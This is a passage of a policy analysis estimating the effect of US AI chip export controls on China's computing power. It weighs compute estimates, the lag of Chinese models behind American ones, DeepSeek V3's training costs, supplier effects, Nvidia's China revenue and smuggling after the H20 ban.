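Two checks give similar totals. Nick Corvino, also writing in ChinaTalk, estimated how much computing power China's AI services would need and arrived at the same 2.8 million. He assumed that Chinese companies use their chips at 20% of capacity. At 40% they would need half as many, so the close agreement is partly luck. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with 1.8 million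 in the first three rows.

Renting is the channel whose size is least certain. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, gives estimates from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is about equal to the post's estimate of all the AI chips available to rent worldwide, so it is a ceiling rather than a likely value.

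ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a newer model to estimate that rented chips were about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, or 1.2 million H100 equivalents, which implies a total of around 6 million. IFP's rented figure is similar, at 1 million, but its total is lower. The November article also casts doubt on the April one. Epoch AI's data show that sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October, so if the rented total was only 1.2 million in November, it was probably well below 1 million in April.

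### How far Chinese models trail

Evaluators usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They take a Chinese model's score, find the first American model to reach that score, and count the time between the two releases. Many compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This roughly compares the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models.

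On its general index of model capability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). The UK AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

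The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on several kinds of task and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's July model significantly weaker than the newest American ones. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it has some interest in the results. But the British result for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to CAISI's.

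Much of the disagreement comes from which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, which raises a model's scores without making it better at anything else. The shorter figures therefore probably understate how far behind Chinese models are, and six to eight months seems a safer estimate than four.

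A lag in months is also a poor measure of the size of the gap, because when the leading models improve quickly, a large difference in scores can correspond to only a few months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in November the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

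### Why model lag is a weak measure of computing power

China's lag of about half a year looks too small if the United States has 16 times as much computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains this with estimates that computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) closes roughly half of that gap, leaving 6.5 months.

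Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so the calculation uses doublings. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings. If four doublings equal 13 months, one equals a little over three months. Distillation has about the same effect as four times the chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

On these numbers, a new rule that took away half of China's computing power would lengthen the lag by only about three months. Evaluators' estimates of the lag already differ by more than that. A serious cut in Chinese access might therefore not show up in the model comparisons, so a steady lag is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

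The size of the distillation effect is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories, compared with six to seven now. This is probably not an independent check, since it builds on the same research. Besides distillation, the estimate counts other sources of help, including published techniques, training environments that Chinese laboratories can buy cheaply, and stolen secrets. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. According to VOA, Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's design.

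In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China could do with its own chips, people and data from what it derives from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. A short lag may therefore mean that chips are getting past the controls, rather than that chips matter little. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has found signs that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to ChinaTalk. The laboratories could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

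Release dates also distort the measured lag. If American laboratories held each new model back for six more months, the lag would at first shrink by six months, although nobody's computing power had changed. It would probably then grow back somewhat, because Chinese laboratories would have older models to learn from.

The lag between the best US and Chinese models doesn't measure how many people can use them. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot came close to the limit of its servers and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free models explain part of that difference, but a company that turns customers away for lack of servers is short of chips.

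### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek's V3 model is the best-known case of a Chinese developer succeeding with weaker chips. The company wrote in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran continuously. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million.

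V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb from the first section, the training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Pretraining, the main stage, used 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each H800 sustained about 340 trillion useful operations a second, around 35% of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so the chips used a smaller share of the speed available to them.

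Those figures are good but not extraordinary. DeepSeek saved mainly by designing a model that needed fewer operations. It also worked around the H800's slow links, for example by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. This took skilled engineering and used up part of the chip, so the slower links still hindered DeepSeek slightly.

DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments on the design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware, which would be about $61 million for 2,048 chips at $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including around 10,000 H100s that it could not have imported legally. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate. In a later paper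 on its R1 model, the company acknowledged using A100s for preparatory work.

Sellers could legally ship the H800 to China until October 2023, and it had all the H100's processing speed. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule set the wrong limit, but it provides almost no evidence about the stricter rules that followed, though critics have cited it as proof that the controls do not work. Under the rules of November 2026, a foreign supplier would need a license to rent DeepSeek a cluster as large as the one that trained V3. Training V3 on the 757 H100s allowed without a license would take about five months.

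DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been funding. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

The shortage also gives Chinese researchers less freedom to try new ideas, which makes it harder to attract people from American laboratories, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Salaries of about an eighth of the American level add to the difficulty. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), scarce computing power also forces companies to choose between better models now and the slower work of becoming independent of American suppliers.

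Redirecting access also takes effort. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Each carried 15 hard drives in a suitcase because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. The lost days and airfares were a small obstacle for a company with access to 300 servers, but the new rule has since made renting that many much harder.

These accounts come from people with reasons to exaggerate. A laboratory can blame a chip shortage to excuse a weak model and appeal for state support, while Huawei's executives have an interest in saying the controls have failed. DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 is more credible than most because the company identifies a specific weakness in its own product.

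### Chips named in research papers

Machine-learning papers often list the chips used, so researchers can also check Chinese papers for chips that the rules should have made difficult to obtain.

In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which focuses on Tencent, Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie found that Chinese companies were using restricted chips and also getting more out of permitted ones. Their main example was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which they concluded was powered by H20 chips. They argued that these efficiency gains had worn away the advantage the controls were meant to protect, and that hardware controls were futile.

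The evidence that the controls shifted companies to permitted chips is stronger than the evidence that they had no effect. A paper that names an H20 shows that Tencent used the permitted chip, as the rule intended. Showing that the controls had no effect would also require knowing how many more models Tencent would have trained with H100s, which research papers can't show.

According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of a sample of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024. This is evidence against the idea that the controls quickly pushed developers to Chinese chips. But much of the period came before the October 2022 rule, and the count gives a small university model the same weight as a flagship model.

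Authors' decisions about which hardware to disclose have become more political. Before 2022, a Chinese team had no reason to hide an A100. Now a team with smuggled B200s has a strong reason to leave out the hardware, while one that used Ascends can win official approval by naming them. A shift toward Chinese chips in published papers would therefore overstate the real shift. DePue's method looks for traces of the hardware in the model itself, which avoids this problem but depends on outsiders interpreting the traces correctly.

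### American suppliers and their Chinese customers

Economists have studied companies on both sides of the controls. The best-known study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors. It uses data on supplier relationships and BIS's listings of Chinese companies to compare American firms whose customers BIS listed with other firms, before and after the listings.

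The affected suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that BIS had not listed. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to predictions based on overall market movements, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also declined.

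This study has the strongest design of any in this section because it has a comparison group, but it measures a different policy. Listing a company restricts sales to one buyer, while ECCN 3A090 restricts a type of chip for a whole country. Most of the suppliers made other products, and the data end before the AI boom. The data also cover only disclosed relationships, so a Chinese customer that switched to a distributor in Singapore would be counted as lost. The results therefore show that the controls cut commercial ties, but not that they cut off supply.

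Nvidia's experience has been quite different. Its annual reports give revenue by the place where it bills the customer:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Total revenue | Billed to China and Hong Kong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% |

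China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in three years, but Nvidia's sales there more than doubled in dollars. These figures include gaming cards and exclude servers that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought through Singapore. Epoch AI estimates that reduced-capability chips for China made up about 15% of Nvidia's chip sales whenever it could legally sell them. Sales of these chips collapsed only after the April 2025 letter on the H20. Licenses then allowed $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping.

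The total revenue that American suppliers have lost because of the controls is hard to estimate. A company that can sell everything it makes loses little when one country stops buying, and computing power is scarce. Amazon, for instance, says it won't have enough to meet its customers' demand this year or next. The losses would become much larger if the shortage ended and customers who had switched to Huawei did not return. So far the clearest losses are on the chips that Nvidia had made for China and could sell to almost nobody else.

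### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because there is no identical country without them to compare with China. Comparing China before and after October 2022 is also a poor measure, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule and demand for AI chips rose sharply around the world. China's purchases therefore rose under the controls, and would presumably have risen further without them.

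The rules also kept changing, and Chinese companies stockpiled whenever they expected a new restriction. They bought A800s and H800s for about a year, then H20s for a little longer. A surge of orders before a deadline makes the controls seem to have little effect at first and a severe one afterward, although part of the later drop comes from buyers using up their stock.

Better algorithms also make the effect of the controls harder to measure. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a cluster of 2,000 chips can do the work of 6,000 after one year and 18,000 after two. Chinese models would therefore improve quickly even if China received no new chips. Looking only at those models would make the controls seem to have had no effect, even though American developers would be applying the same methods to far larger clusters.

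Money is the other limit on Chinese companies. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Some of the American lead would therefore exist even without export controls.

The estimated effect depends heavily on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other newly restricted countries had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data center revenue. If Chinese companies had kept 20 to 25% of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, they would have had 4 to 5 million. In the middle case above, they had 2.8 million, so the controls would have reduced their computing power by roughly 30 to 45%. The reduction would have been more than half in the low case and little or nothing in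 the high case. If Chinese companies could have afforded only 14% of the world's chips, the controls would have caused no overall reduction in the middle case.

The controls have probably caused Chinese companies a substantial loss of computing capacity. These companies tried to buy more chips than they got, so money was not their only limit. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their data centers in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled China's rented capacity. Companies sometimes ask for more than they need when they expect a refusal, but prices for Nvidia servers in China also suggest unmet demand.

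IFP modeled a scenario with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, and estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Most of that range comes from whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

ChinaTalk estimated how much the November rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of computing power, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a bit more than a month, so stopping half of it would delay them by five to six months. How much the rule stops depends on enforcement, which accounts for about half of the spread in the results. One of the main doubts is the exemption for recommender systems. The operator of the two largest sites in Malaysia's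 Johor state earns 69% of its revenue from a single technology company with a video platform, probably ByteDance, which could claim that its chips only recommend videos.

Short episodes are a more direct test of the controls, because less else changes in a few months. When the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies had about 1.3 million on order, equal to 195,000 H100s in processing speed. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in China over roughly the next three months. Epoch AI estimates that this bought about 24,000 chips with the speed of 44,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the processing speed on order. If only a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, as Epoch AI assumes for diversion cases, smuggled chips could have replaced about 90% of the lost speed.

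Smuggling replaced much less of the H20's memory bandwidth than of its computing power. The reported smuggled chips had about 3% of the memory bandwidth of the lost order, and four times as many would have had around 11%. Over those months, smuggling may have replaced most of the computing power useful for training, but the ban still removed most of the capacity for serving users. The comparison is rough because Nvidia would not have delivered the whole order within three months. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July, which suggests that buyers had treated them partly as replacements. Beijing then discouraged H20 purchases, so it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

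After the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and China's recorded imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This is one of the largest effects measured from a single rule. Customs data cannot show how much of the trade moved to other countries or continued under false descriptions.
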